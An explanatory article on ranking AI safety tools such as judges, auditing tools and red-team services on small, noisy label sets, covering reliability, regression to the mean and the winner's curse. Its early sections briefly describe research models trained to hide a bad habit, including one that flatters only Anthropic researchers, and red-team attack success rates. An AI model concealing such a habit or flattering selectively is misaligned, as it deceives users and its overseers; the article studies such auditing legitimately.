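# Ranking AI safety tools on few and noisy labels without rewarding luck

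## What is being ranked, and what feedback is there to rank it on?

AI safety tools are programs that find or judge unsafe behaviour in AI systems. Companies that train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use them before and after releasing a model. Government institutes, academic groups and security firms use them too. The tools often give conflicting results, so people choosing between them try several on the same cases and rank them by how often each is right.

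The number of cases is often small. *GreyZone* (2026), a benchmark with a public leaderboard, compares four services that automatically attack AI applications to find their weak points. It tests them on 46 attack scenarios. With so few cases, some tools will score above their real level and others below it by luck alone, and a reader of the leaderboard cannot tell which.

### What it means for a tool to be right

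An evaluator, or judge, is a model or classifier that decides whether an AI system's output is harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where judges disagreed. Llama 3, asked for fake news, wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation, flagged the story for violence, while two other judges treated it as parody. A judge is right when its verdict matches the one a careful person would reach using a written definition of harm. The definition that Wan and colleagues wrote for their own labelling counts fake news as harmful only if it could plausibly do harm, so flagging the pirate story was presumably a mistake. The same definition counts instructions for weapons or hacking as harmful even if they would not work.

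An auditing tool helps an investigator find what is wrong with a model when nobody has said what to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained language models to hide one bad habit each, then had an AI investigator examine them with various tools. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. A tool that makes the model write the user's half of the conversation exposed this habit, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator makes ten guesses at the end, and the tool scores a hit if any of them names the hidden habit.

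A red-team tool writes prompts or takes actions meant to make an AI system do something its owner has forbidden. People usually report its attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which a judge decides that the tool obtained harmful output. The judge's decision is correct only if the harm is real. *GreyZone* has an unusually firm test for this. Each scenario comes with a security policy, and separate programs check what the application did as well as what it wrote. Most red-teaming has no such program, because the state of a database doesn't show whether a paragraph of text is harmful.

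### Where the labels come from

A label is one checked verdict on whether a tool was right in one case, and a tool's record is all the labels it has so far. For auditing tools, the cleanest labels come from planted behaviours, because whoever trained the model knows the answer. But someone has to train each model, which limits the supply. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with only 14 different behaviours among them, so they provide fewer than 56 separate tests of what a tool can find. Human auditors run out of models even faster, because a team that has learned what was wrong with a model cannot audit it again.

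Planted labels can also mislead. Narrow extra training may leave clearer traces than a fault that arose on its own, which would make every tool look better than it is. The original model may also have quirks, and a tool that reports one of those is marked wrong even though the quirk is real. A tool's score also depends partly on how the test's makers planted the fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes clinical models with planted race, gender and age biases, and an AI auditor that tried to recover them. The more often a model put its bias into words, the more often the auditor succeeded (a correlation of 0.79).

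Judges and red-team tools mostly rely on human checking, which is expensive and slow. *LLM judges on trial*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives this as the reason for the move to automatic grading. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judges under adversarial attack, the research team labelled 2,370 outputs itself and paid for another 4,272. It could afford to label only outputs that one automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, because some attacks make up to 10,000 attempts per request and nearly all of them fail. These labels reveal the judge's false alarms but not the harmful outputs it passed as safe, because no human checked those.

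Most checks are far smaller. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), one annotator checked a safety judge on 185 responses. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) used six annotators and 90 items, with two annotators per item. The two gave the same answer 88.9% of the time, and the judge matched individual annotators 86.7% of the time. A judge that always agreed with one annotator in each pair would therefore still disagree with the other on about one item in nine.

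The choice of raters can matter more than how many there are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) ran one judge over 1,600 summaries of news articles that both experts and paid online crowdworkers had rated. The judge's scores correlated 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers agreed well with each other, so carelessness does not explain the gap. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts saw each other's first ratings, which may explain some of it. The same thing could easily happen with safety cases. Wan and colleagues point out that an annotator who can program will notice that malicious code is broken, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

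User votes might avoid the cost, but the nearest evidence, which comes from chatbots in general, suggests they are less reliable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) lists a reported human agreement of 66% for Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for the better of two answers, and 81% for MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions. Votes on safety tools would probably be worse, and there would be fewer of them because few people use any one auditing tool. Those who do are using it because they don't know the answer, and although they notice a false alarm that blocks their work, they seldom notice a danger that the tool missed.

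That leaves confirmed incidents, where an AI system did harm and somebody traced the cause. These labels are the closest to what people care about, but they are also the rarest, and they arrive late, perhaps after the tool's maker has replaced the version that failed. They can also show only a tool's misses, because a fault caught in time causes no incident.

Because all four sources provide so little feedback, a model judge often replaces the human labeller. Sheshadri and colleagues use a language model to decide whether any of the investigator's ten guesses matches the planted behaviour. This makes labels easier to obtain, but the judge makes errors, and some of them are systematic. The AI Security Institute notes that judges tend to give higher grades to models from their own family and to longer answers.

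### Scores, true hit rates and luck

Suppose for now that every label is correct. A tool's observed score is the share of its labelled cases that it got right. Its true hit rate is the share it would get right over an unlimited number of relevant cases. When people call one tool better than another, they mean that its true hit rate is higher, but nobody can observe that rate directly.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for attack success rates. In its example, two attack methods succeed 65% and 40% of the time in an experiment. The first method clearly did better in that experiment. But the claim that it is the better method also covers attempts nobody has made yet, and it concerns success as an expert would define it, which may differ from what the available judge counted as success. The claim also assumes an agreed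 range of requests, since a high success rate on flattery matters little to someone worried about sabotage.

Sampling error is the difference between observed score and true hit rate that comes from having few cases. Its typical size, the standard error, follows from a short formula, where p is the true hit rate and n the number of labels:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a tool with a true hit rate of 0.60, the standard error on 25 labels is √(0.24/25), or about 0.098. The tool gets 15 cases right on average, but anything from 10 to 20, an observed score of 0.40 to 0.80, would be unremarkable. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

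Whether an error of 0.10 is large depends on how far apart the tools really are, and reliability puts the two together. It is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from real differences between tools, on a scale from 0 to 1. The idea is an old one in testing, and statisticians now apply it to hospitals and doctors, whom insurers and governments rank on limited numbers of patients. Nieser and Harris (2024), in *Comparing methods for assessing the reliability of health care quality measures*, write each observed score as true quality plus random error. If the error has nothing to do with the quality, the two variances (squared standard deviations) add up, and

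reliability = variance of true hit rates / (variance of true hit rates + variance of sampling error)

Reliability is also the correlation between the two sets of scores we would get if we tested all the tools twice, on separate sets of cases.

A test's reliability therefore depends on the group being tested as well as on the test itself. *The Reliability of Provider Profiling* (Adams 2009, RAND) stresses that a measure that separates one group of doctors well may be useless for another group whose members are all about equally good. Similarly, if every auditing tool improved until they were all nearly equal, a leaderboard that was once informative would rank them mostly by luck, even though the test had not changed.

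High reliability also doesn't mean that the labels measure the right thing. In Narayanan's data, the experts' average ratings of coherence had a reliability of 0.79 and the crowd's had 0.83, but the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.04.

### Twenty auditing tools with 25 labels each

In an invented example, twenty auditing tools have 25 labels each. The labels are correct, and the cases are independent and of the right kind. Real leaderboards rarely meet all these conditions, so the example shows how luck affects a ranking even in a favorable case.

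The tools' true hit rates have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.08, so about two thirds of them lie between 0.52 and 0.68, and rates above 0.75 are rare. The example draws these rates from a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, as a hit rate must. Its shape depends on two numbers, a and b. The mean is a/(a + b), and for a given mean, a larger sum a + b puts the rates closer to it. The example uses a = 21.9 and b = 14.6 because they produce the chosen mean and spread. The mean is 21.9/36.5 = 0.60, and the variance is 0.60 × 0.40/(36.5 + 1) = 0.0064, which is 0.08 squared.

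This choice also makes reliability easy to calculate. Nieser and Harris show that when true rates follow a beta distribution and each case is simply right or wrong, reliability is n/(a + b + n). For the twenty tools, that is 25/(25 + 36.5), or about 0.41. The standard deviation of sampling error is about 0.10, while that of the tools' true rates is only 0.08, so somewhat more than half of the variation on this leaderboard is luck.

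Health care data suggest that a reliability of 0.41 is not too pessimistic. Nieser and Harris looked at how often 141 medical centres for American veterans wrote a timely safety plan for patients at high risk of suicide. Using all the data, with a median of 116 patients per centre, they estimated reliability at 0.78 to 0.88, depending on the method. When they cut the records to a median of 23 patients per centre, the estimates fell to between 0.35 and 0.62. However, the 0.41 figure depends heavily on the assumed spread of 0.08 in the twenty tools' true hit rates. If that spread were twice as wide, the same 25 labels would give a reliability of about 0.75.

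### Which tool, how good, and how do they all compare?

People use rankings to answer different questions. A company with time to run only one auditing tool wants to know which to use. A team that has already picked its tool wants to know how well it will perform, because that determines how many hidden faults it will miss. A funder may care about the whole field, including how far the best tools are ahead of the rest. These uses depend on the tools' order, individual values and spread, respectively, and Shen and Louis (1998) showed in *Triple-goal estimates in two-stage hierarchical models* that no single set of estimates is best for all three.

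If a team wants to know how well its tool will do, the right statistic is the best single guess at the tool's true hit rate, given its record and what is known about tools in general. A company choosing among tools may need a different statistic. In *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models*, Lin, Louis and colleagues (2006) prove that sorting candidates by their probability of belonging to a top group, such as the best tenth, gives the fewest expected mistakes in picking out that group. Two tools may have the same best-guess hit rate, somewhat below the level of the top group, but one has 25 labels and the other has 400. The tool with 25 labels is then more likely to be in the top group, and also more likely to be poor, because less is known about it.

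Answering the funder's question about spread requires yet another set of numbers. In the running example, the true standard deviation is 0.08. The observed scores overstate it, at about 0.125, and the best single guesses understate it, at about 0.05.

When units have different amounts of data, their order depends on the ranking method. Lin and colleagues note that sorting by raw scores tends to put the units with the least data at both ends of the list, while sorting by statistical significance tends to put the units with the most data there. They add that even the best possible ranks can perform poorly in realistic settings. The order of the twenty tools doesn't depend on which of these methods is used, because each tool has 25 labels. The tool with the highest observed score is the best choice, but that score is a poor predictor of how well it will do.

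## Why does the tool at the top look better than it is?

A tool's observed score is its true hit rate plus sampling error, or luck. On average, high scores include more good luck than bad, and we can calculate how much from the numbers in the running example.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose one of the twenty auditing tools gets 20 of its 25 cases right, an observed score of 0.80. Its true hit rate might be 0.80, or it might be 0.70 with good luck or 0.90 with bad luck. The tools' true hit rates centre on 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.08, so a tool at 0.70 is fairly common and one at 0.90 is very rare. A score of 0.80 is therefore much more likely to reflect good luck than bad, and tools that score 0.80 have an average true hit rate below 0.80.

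How far below depends on reliability. To predict one quantity from another with a straight line, statisticians use a slope equal to the covariance of the two (a measure of how much they vary together) divided by the variance of the quantity they already know, which here is the observed score. If luck has nothing to do with how good a tool is, the covariance of true hit rates and observed scores is just the variance of the true hit rates. Dividing that by the variance of observed scores gives reliability, so

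expected true hit rate = group average + reliability × (observed score − group average)

For the tool that scored 0.80, this is 0.60 + 0.41 × 0.20, or about 0.68. On average, less than half of such a tool's lead over the group is real. The straight line is exact in the running example because the true hit rates follow a beta distribution, with parameters a and b. A tool with x right answers out of n has an expected true hit rate of (a + x)/(a + b + n). For the tool that scored 0.80, that is 41.9/61.5, again about 0.68. Low scores understate the true hit rate on average, so a tool that got only 10 cases right, scoring 0.40, has an expected true hit rate of 0.52.

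If someone tested both tools on 25 new cases, the tool that scored 0.80 would get about 0.68 on average and the tool that scored 0.40 would get about 0.52, although neither had changed. This is called regression to the mean, and Francis Galton described it in 1886 after comparing the heights of parents and their adult children. The children of unusually tall parents were also taller than average, but typically by only about two thirds as much as their parents.

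People often look for a cause when extreme scores move back towards the average. *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) describes economists who saw businesses drift towards the average and took the drift for an economic process. Another example is the "sophomore slump" in sport, where a worse season is likely after an especially good one. The same mistake would be easy to make with safety tools. When last year's best auditing tool does worse on a new set of models, its users may decide that models have become harder to audit. The maker of the tool that scored 0.40 may rewrite its instructions, see the score rise to 0.52 on new cases and conclude that the rewrite worked. To check, the maker would have to run the old version on the new cases too.

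### The best of twenty

The tool at the top of a leaderboard has the highest of many scores, so its score is usually well above average. The winner's curse is the average amount by which that score exceeds the tool's true hit rate. The name comes from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates the prize's value tends to win.

The first step is to estimate how high the top score is likely to be. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected number of standard deviations between the highest score and the average depends only on how many scores there are. Statisticians have tabulated it as 0.56 for two scores, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. The observed scores in the running example have a standard deviation of about 0.125, so the best of twenty should score about 0.60 + 1.87 × 0.125, or 0.83.

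The formula for regression to the mean then gives the winner an expected true hit rate of 0.60 + 0.41 × 0.23, or about 0.70. The formula still applies when a tool is chosen because it came first. The group average and spread are known in this example, so a tool with a score of 0.84 has the same expected true hit rate whether it came first or fifth, and the other tools' scores add no information about it beyond its own record.

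Before rounding, the difference between the two figures is just under 0.14, and in general

winner's curse = (1 − reliability) × (expected maximum in standard deviations) × (standard deviation of observed scores)

The normal curve is an approximation, because no tool can get more than 25 cases right. An exact calculation with the beta distribution gives 0.82 and 0.69 instead of 0.83 and 0.70.

A team that relies on the score would expect the tool to miss 17 of every 100 hidden faults, but on average it will miss about 30. A tool that got 21 of 25 cases right, a score of 0.84, has less than a 1% chance of a true hit rate that high.

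Luck also exaggerates the winner's lead. Among twenty tools, the runner-up should score about 0.78, nearly 0.06 behind the winner, but the expected difference in their true hit rates is only about 0.02. Luck tends to make the lowest-scoring tool look worse than it is. That tool should score about 0.37, while its expected true hit rate is about 0.50.

### What makes the gap larger or smaller

The winner's curse depends on the number of tools, the number of labels and how much the tools really differ. The table changes one of these at a time, starting from the running example. All figures are expected values from the normal approximation, and the last column is calculated from unrounded values.

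| Tools | Labels per tool | Standard deviation of true hit rates | Top score | True hit rate of the top-scoring tool | Winner's curse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
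| 20 | 25 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

The approximation is least accurate when scores are close to 1. The exact winner's curse is about 0.17 for a hundred tools and about 0.08 for the wide spread of 0.16.

Comparing more tools makes the top score more misleading, but it also tends to give a better winner, because a larger group probably contains better tools. With a hundred tools instead of five, the winner's expected true hit rate rises from 0.66 to 0.73, while its score rises from 0.75 to 0.91. A larger group therefore helps someone choosing a tool, as long as they don't treat the winner's score as its true hit rate.

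In this example, using four times as many labels cuts the winner's curse to a third of its size, because the extra labels reduce the luck in each score and also make it less likely that a tool ranks first by luck.

The bottom row of the table shows twenty identical tools, each with a true hit rate of 0.60. One of them will still come first by luck alone, with an expected score of 0.78, which overstates its true hit rate by 0.18. Extra labels help less here because the winner's lead is always due to luck. Four times as many labels would only halve this winner's curse, to 0.09. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for leaderboards of language models. When several models tie for the best true score, the winner's expected overstatement falls as one over the square root of the number of test tasks. They consider the winner's curse worst when competition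 at the top is close, and estimate that it adds between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points to the top score on 14 benchmarks.

A reader can't tell from the top score alone whether the tools on a leaderboard really differ. Identical tools produce a lower top score than tools that really differ, 0.78 against 0.83, even though more of that score is luck. The reader would need to compare the spread of all the scores with the spread that luck alone would produce.

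### Why unbiased scores still disappoint

Each tool's score in the example is an unbiased estimate, so over many repetitions of the test it would average out at the tool's true hit rate. The bias appears only when someone picks the largest score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for decisions in general. For example, if a company always picks the project with the highest estimated value, the projects it picks will on average be worth less than estimated, even if its analysts don't systematically overestimate any particular project.

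The result doesn't require normal distributions or equal records. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let A be the tool with the highest observed score and B the tool with the highest true hit rate, which may be the same tool. A's score is at least as high as B's, and A's true hit rate is no higher than B's, so the difference between score and true hit rate is at least as large for A as for B. The test results don't affect which tool is B, so B's difference averages zero. A's difference must therefore average zero or more.

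The winning score is too high on average except in special cases, such as when the best tool is so far ahead that it always wins. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three alternatives with equally spaced true values. When neighbours were one standard error apart, the best alternative won 73% of the time, and the winning estimate was too high by 0.54 standard errors on average. For tools with 25 labels each, that corresponds roughly to true hit rates of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, and a winning score about 0.05 too high. With twice the spacing, the best alternative won 92% of the time and the overstatement fell to 0.21 standard errors. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007), which fixed a simulation error that had led the original paper to report 0.22 instead of 0.54.

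Luck that all the tools share doesn't contribute to the winner's curse. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equally good alternatives whose estimates are each as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and people choose the higher one. If the errors are always equal, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time and the average error is zero. Similarly, when every auditing tool is tested on the same 25 models, an unusually easy set raises all the scores but doesn't help any particular tool come first. If the sampling errors of twenty identical tools had a correlation of 0.5, the winner's curse would fall from 0.18 to about 0.13. The running example assumes independent errors, so its figures are probably somewhat high for leaderboards with a common test set.

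### Is the top tool still the best choice?

When tools have equally long records and luck affects their scores equally, the tool with the highest score is still the best guess, so the luck in its score is no reason to choose a different one. For example, if one tool has a true hit rate of 0.70 and another has 0.60, changing a wrong answer in a record to a right one multiplies the odds that the record came from the better tool by (0.70/0.60) × (0.40/0.30), or about 1.56. This factor is above 1 for any two different hit rates, so more right answers always make a better tool more likely, however the true hit rates are distributed.

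Choosing the top-scoring tool is still better than choosing at random. In the running example, the expected true hit rate is 0.60 for a tool picked at random, about 0.70 for the top-scoring tool, and about 0.75 for the tool with the highest true rate. Choosing by score therefore gives about two thirds of the possible improvement, even though more than half of the variation on the leaderboard is luck.

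The overstatement causes trouble when people compare the winner with something outside the leaderboard. Suppose a team already uses an auditing tool whose long record shows a true hit rate close to 0.75, and the winner of a new leaderboard scores 0.83. Switching looks like a gain of 8 points, but on average it would be a loss of about 5. A company deciding whether any tool is good enough to replace some of its human auditors has the same problem, because it compares a score with a fixed requirement, and the winner's score is the one most likely to pass by luck.

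### Short records at both ends of the table

On a real leaderboard, some tools have longer records than others because they have been around longer. Luck affects short records more, so they produce more of the very high and very low scores. The tool with the highest score may therefore not be the best choice.

Wainer's article is about what happens when people overlook this. One of his examples is kidney cancer in American counties. The counties with the lowest rates and those with the highest are mostly rural, lie in the Midwest, South and West, and are often next to each other. Both groups have small populations. A county of 100 people with no deaths from kidney cancer has one of the lowest rates in the country, and a single death would give it one of the highest. In counties with millions of people, the rate is always close to 5 per 100,000. Someone who looked only at the counties with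 the lowest rates might conclude that clean country living protects people.

Wainer also gives the example of small schools, which American foundations began to support in the 1990s, partly because they were unusually common among the schools with the best results. He and Harris Zwerling checked this using the reading scores of fifth-grade pupils in 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the 50 best schools were among the smallest 3%, four times as many as expected if size made no difference, but so were nine of the 50 worst. Across all the schools, fifth-grade results had no apparent relation to size, and among eleventh-grade pupils the larger schools did better. The Gates Foundation, which had been one of the main supporters of small schools, announced in 2005 that it was moving away from splitting up large ones.

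Most safety tools with few labels are new. A tool with a true hit rate of 0.60 has a 17% chance of scoring 0.80 or more on 10 labels, a 3% chance on 25 labels, and a less than one in 10,000 chance on 100 labels. The chances of scoring 0.40 or less are similar. A leaderboard that mixes old and new tools will therefore tend to have new ones at the top and bottom, even if they are no better or worse than old ones. Someone who reads only the first few rows would conclude that the field is improving quickly.

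A tool with a lower score can be the better choice. Suppose one tool gets 9 out of 10 right and another gets 75 out of 100, and both come from the same group as the tools in the running example. Ten labels give a reliability of only 0.22, so by the formula for regression to the mean, the first tool's expected true hit rate is about 0.66, down from a score of 0.90. A hundred labels give a reliability of 0.73, so the second tool's expected true hit rate is about 0.71, down from 0.75. Shrinkage is based on sorting by these expected rates instead of by raw scores.

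### When a very high score is a bad sign

Luck can affect some tools more than others for reasons nobody can see, which makes it harder to deal with than a short record. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu studied this problem in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (2012) and showed that the very best results can come from people or firms with lower expected ability than those whose results are merely good.

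*Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a blog post on later research, describes a model by Denrell and Liu in which imaginary agents go through a series of trials, and early success makes later success more likely. Very able agents are rare and would do well anyway, so this effect helps them little. Agents of moderate ability are much more common, and some of them reach the top because of a lucky start. Denrell and Liu's later paper, *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*, explains that this pattern depends on the strength of the effect varying between settings without the observer knowing how strong it is. An extreme outcome then suggests that the effect was strong, and therefore that the outcome contains little information about ability.

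To see how this could happen on a leaderboard, suppose that two of the twenty tools in the running example are each tested on 25 near-copies of one case, such as the same hidden habit planted in 25 similar models. Each of these tools gets either all 25 right or all 25 wrong. Whoever compiles the leaderboard doesn't know about the copies and sees 25 labels for every tool. Each of the two tools has a 60% chance of a perfect score, while a tool tested on 25 separate cases has a chance of about one in 10,000. A perfect score therefore almost certainly comes from the copies and gives only as much evidence as one label. The expected true hit rate is then about 0.61 for a tool with 25 out of 25, compared with 0.68 for a tool with 20 out of 25.

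Milder versions of this extreme case have much less effect. If a fifth of the tools had records worth five separate cases each, a rough calculation with normal curves puts the expected true hit rate at 0.67 for a score of 0.80, 0.68 for a score of 0.90 and 0.67 for a perfect score. Above a certain point, a higher score would no longer point to a better tool. Partial copies are quite likely in practice, because the 56 models in AuditBench share only 14 behaviours. But copies that affect every tool equally would only make the whole leaderboard less reliable, without making the top score worse than the ones below it.

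Evidence for the stronger effect comes from other fields. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) reports an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American music charts between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 placed their next single between 40 and 45 on average, while acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best next singles. But hit songs spread by word of mouth, which amplifies early luck, and nothing closely similar happens when a tool is tested on a fixed set of cases. A ranking of safety tools by number of users would resemble the charts more closely.

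The effect requires luck to be large compared with the real differences between tools, so that skill alone can rarely produce the highest scores. It also requires either that only some tools can get very lucky, or that luck has a long-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve. Either can break the monotone likelihood ratio condition, under which each improvement in the score makes a better tool more likely, so a higher score always means a higher expected true hit rate. As shown above, this condition holds for equal records of independent cases.

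Whoever compiles the ranking can also avoid the problem if they can find out which records are erratic. In the example with the copies, anyone who looked at the cases would count each set of 25 as one label, and the two perfect scores would drop to the middle of the ranking.

New tests solve the problem if the luck in them is new, even when nobody can identify the erratic records. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated 50 firms, on average half of them highly skilled, and replaced the worst-performing tenth in every period. When each firm kept its initial luck and that luck was long-tailed, the proportion of skilled firms rose at first and then fell back almost to half, because only firms with enormous initial luck survived for long. When luck was redrawn each period from the same long-tailed distribution, the proportion kept rising. Repeatedly dropping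 the lowest-scoring safety tools based on their old records could likewise end up favouring erratic ones, but testing the remaining tools on new, separate cases in each round would avoid this.

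## How much of a ranking is luck?

The calculations so far relied on knowing how much the tools' true hit rates vary, but a real leaderboard shows only the scores. Two simple checks, one using the spread of the scores and the other using a second set of labels, give a rough idea of how much luck affected the scores. More elaborate methods put a range around each tool's rank or list the tools that could still be the best.

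### Is the spread wider than luck would produce?

In the running example, the twenty auditing tools' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.125, compared with 0.098 from luck alone. A chi-square test checks whether a difference like this is too large to be luck. When every tool has n labels and the average score is m, the statistic is

chi-square = n × (sum of squared differences between each score and m) / (m(1 − m))

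For twenty identical tools, this averages 19, one less than the number of tools, and exceeds 30.1 only 5% of the time. Anyone who gets more than 30.1 can therefore conclude that the tools differ, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

In the running example, the expected value is about 31, barely above the cutoff of 30.1, so the test misses the real differences about half the time. A result below the cutoff is therefore weak evidence that the tools are equal. With 50 labels per tool, the test would detect the differences about 83% of the time, and with 100 labels about 98%.

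The same statistic can be used to estimate reliability. With luck alone, the statistic would be about 19, so luck's share of the variation is roughly 19 divided by the statistic, and reliability is 1 minus that share. A value of 31 gives 0.39, close to the true 0.41. But twenty tools are too few for a precise estimate. On nine out of ten leaderboards like this one, the statistic would fall between about 17 and 49, which give reliability estimates of 0 and 0.61.

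For an even quicker gauge, Xu and colleagues suggest dividing the gap between the highest and lowest scores by the standard error of one score. Ten equally good models would span about 3 standard errors by luck. On the 14 language-model benchmarks they examined, this gap ranged from 2.7 to 51.4 standard errors, with a median of 14.8, so the models on most of them clearly differ in quality. The leaders are much closer together, and on six of the benchmarks the top ten were within 3 standard errors of each other. The twenty auditing tools span about 4.7 standard errors, compared with the 3.7 expected from twenty equally good tools.

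The chi-square test assumes that each tool's luck is independent. Tools tested on the same cases share some of their luck, so luck spreads their scores less than the test assumes, and the test misses more real differences. A shuffling test avoids this problem. It randomly reassigns the right and wrong verdicts on each case among the tools, recalculates the spread of the scores, and repeats this several thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a spread at least as wide as the real one, the tools probably differ.

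Near-copies of a case, by contrast, widen the spread even if the tools are equally good in general, because a tool that happens to suit one copy does well on all of them. The shuffle should therefore move all the verdicts on a group of copies together.

### Testing the tools twice

Reliability is the correlation between scores on two separate sets of cases, so labeling a second set gives a direct estimate of it. For the twenty tools, the correlation should be about 0.41.

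Someone with only one set can split it in half. Each half has about 12 labels, so the expected correlation r is lower, about 0.26. The Spearman-Brown formula converts this to the reliability of the full record:

reliability = 2r/(1 + r)

For r = 0.26, this gives 0.52/1.26, or 0.41 again. Averaging over many random splits makes the result depend less on any one split. Near-copies have to stay in the same half, because otherwise the two halves share some of their luck and the correlation is too high.

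This check is also imprecise when there are few tools. With twenty tools, an observed correlation of 0.41 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0 to 0.72.

Hospitals and doctors get new scores every year, so we can compare their rankings from one year to the next. *Annual league tables of mortality in neonatal intensive care units* followed nine British units for six years and found that their ranks fluctuated substantially. In New York, which published death rates for named heart surgeons, 46% of the surgeons moved from one half of the list to the other within a year. If the rankings had been pure luck, about 50% would have moved. If the scores are normally distributed, 46% implies a correlation of only about 0.13 between the two years.

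Critics took the surgeons' changes in rank as a sign that the state had adjusted badly for how ill the patients were. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, reply that such changes are inevitable when the people being ranked perform broadly alike. In the running example, about 37% of the tools would move between the top and bottom halves of the ranking from one set of 25 labels to another, even though the tools themselves stayed the same.

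### A range for each rank

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter wanted league tables to show how uncertain each position was. They simulated many sets of plausible true values, ranked the institutions in each set, and reported the range that held 95% of each institution's simulated ranks. When they applied this to 17 of the New York surgeons, they could place only five confidently in the upper or lower half, although adjusted death rates ran from 1.04% to 5.45%.

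Schools were similarly hard to separate. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter took results from 325 English schools and colleges, adjusted for pupils' earlier exam results, and compared a random sample of 75. About two thirds of the possible pairs were too close to tell apart. They concluded that a ranking can be used to pick out a few institutions at the extremes for closer study, but not to judge any one of them. Marshall and Spiegelhalter reached a similar conclusion in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* and warned that small clinics were the most likely to get undeserved blame or credit.

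Simulated ranks can mislead when many tools are nearly equal. Among twenty identical tools, the luckiest should score about 0.78. A simulation centred on the observed scores treats that tool's lead as real, adds new random noise, and usually puts the tool near the top again. The resulting range of ranks looks informative even though the tools don't differ. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) shows that when a unit is tied with others, the chance that such a range contains its true rank can fall towards zero as the number of units grows.

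Their own method works from differences between units. To find the possible ranks of one tool, it takes three steps:

1. Calculate the difference between this tool's score and every other tool's score.
2. Put an interval around each difference, wide enough that all the intervals are right at once with 95% probability.
3. Count the tools that are clearly better and the tools that are clearly worse, meaning those whose interval lies entirely on one side of zero.

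With p tools, a tool's best possible rank is the number of clearly better tools plus 1, and its worst is p minus the number of clearly worse tools. The width in step 2 comes from simulating the likely size of the largest error among the differences, relative to its standard error. The free software *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) does this.

Mogstad and colleagues illustrate the method by ranking five American areas on how well children from poor families do later in life. Trenton came third with 0.433. Linton, at 0.608, was clearly better, and Albany, at 0.331, was clearly worse. Gordon, at 0.443, was too close to Trenton to tell which was better. The same was true of Jordan, at 0.413, because its estimate had a large standard error. Trenton's true rank could therefore be 2, 3 or 4.

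A user who cares about one tool needs intervals only for the differences that involve it. A claim about the whole ranking requires wider intervals, because they have to cover the differences between all pairs of tools at once. In the running example, two tools chosen in advance must differ by about 0.27 to be distinguishable at the usual 5% level. For a claim that covers all 190 pairs, the difference must be about 0.49. The expected gap between the first and last tool is only 0.46, so on most leaderboards like this one, every tool would get a range of ranks from 1 to 20.

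Rank ranges aren't always this wide. Mogstad and colleagues found that they were narrow enough to be informative when ranking countries by school test results and the 50 most populous American commuting zones by social mobility. When they ranked all counties instead, the ranges were so wide that the ranking was largely uninformative.

A housing experiment in and around Seattle helped poor families move to neighbourhoods that scored in the top third for mobility. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility Across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (2022), a policy brief from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, reports that all but two of the 397 neighbourhoods could plausibly have belonged in that top third. The chosen neighbourhoods are probably still somewhat better on average, but the data did not support treating them as a separate class.

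Some differences are also too small to matter. In a demonstration on MMLU, a multi-subject exam for language models, *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) counted two models as different only if their accuracy differed by more than 2 percentage points. Rank ranges that had been clearly separate then overlapped. The paper also found that rankings varied substantially between subjects, so part of the uncertainty comes from which subjects an exam includes. Similarly, the rank of an auditing tool that is good at finding flattery but poor at finding sabotage would depend on which of these the test includes.

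All these ranges assume a single calculation, after a number of labels fixed in advance. People usually look at a leaderboard while results are still coming in, and each look is another chance to be misled. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models and checked the results 200 times as they arrived. Ranges that should have had a 5% risk of error were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of the runs.

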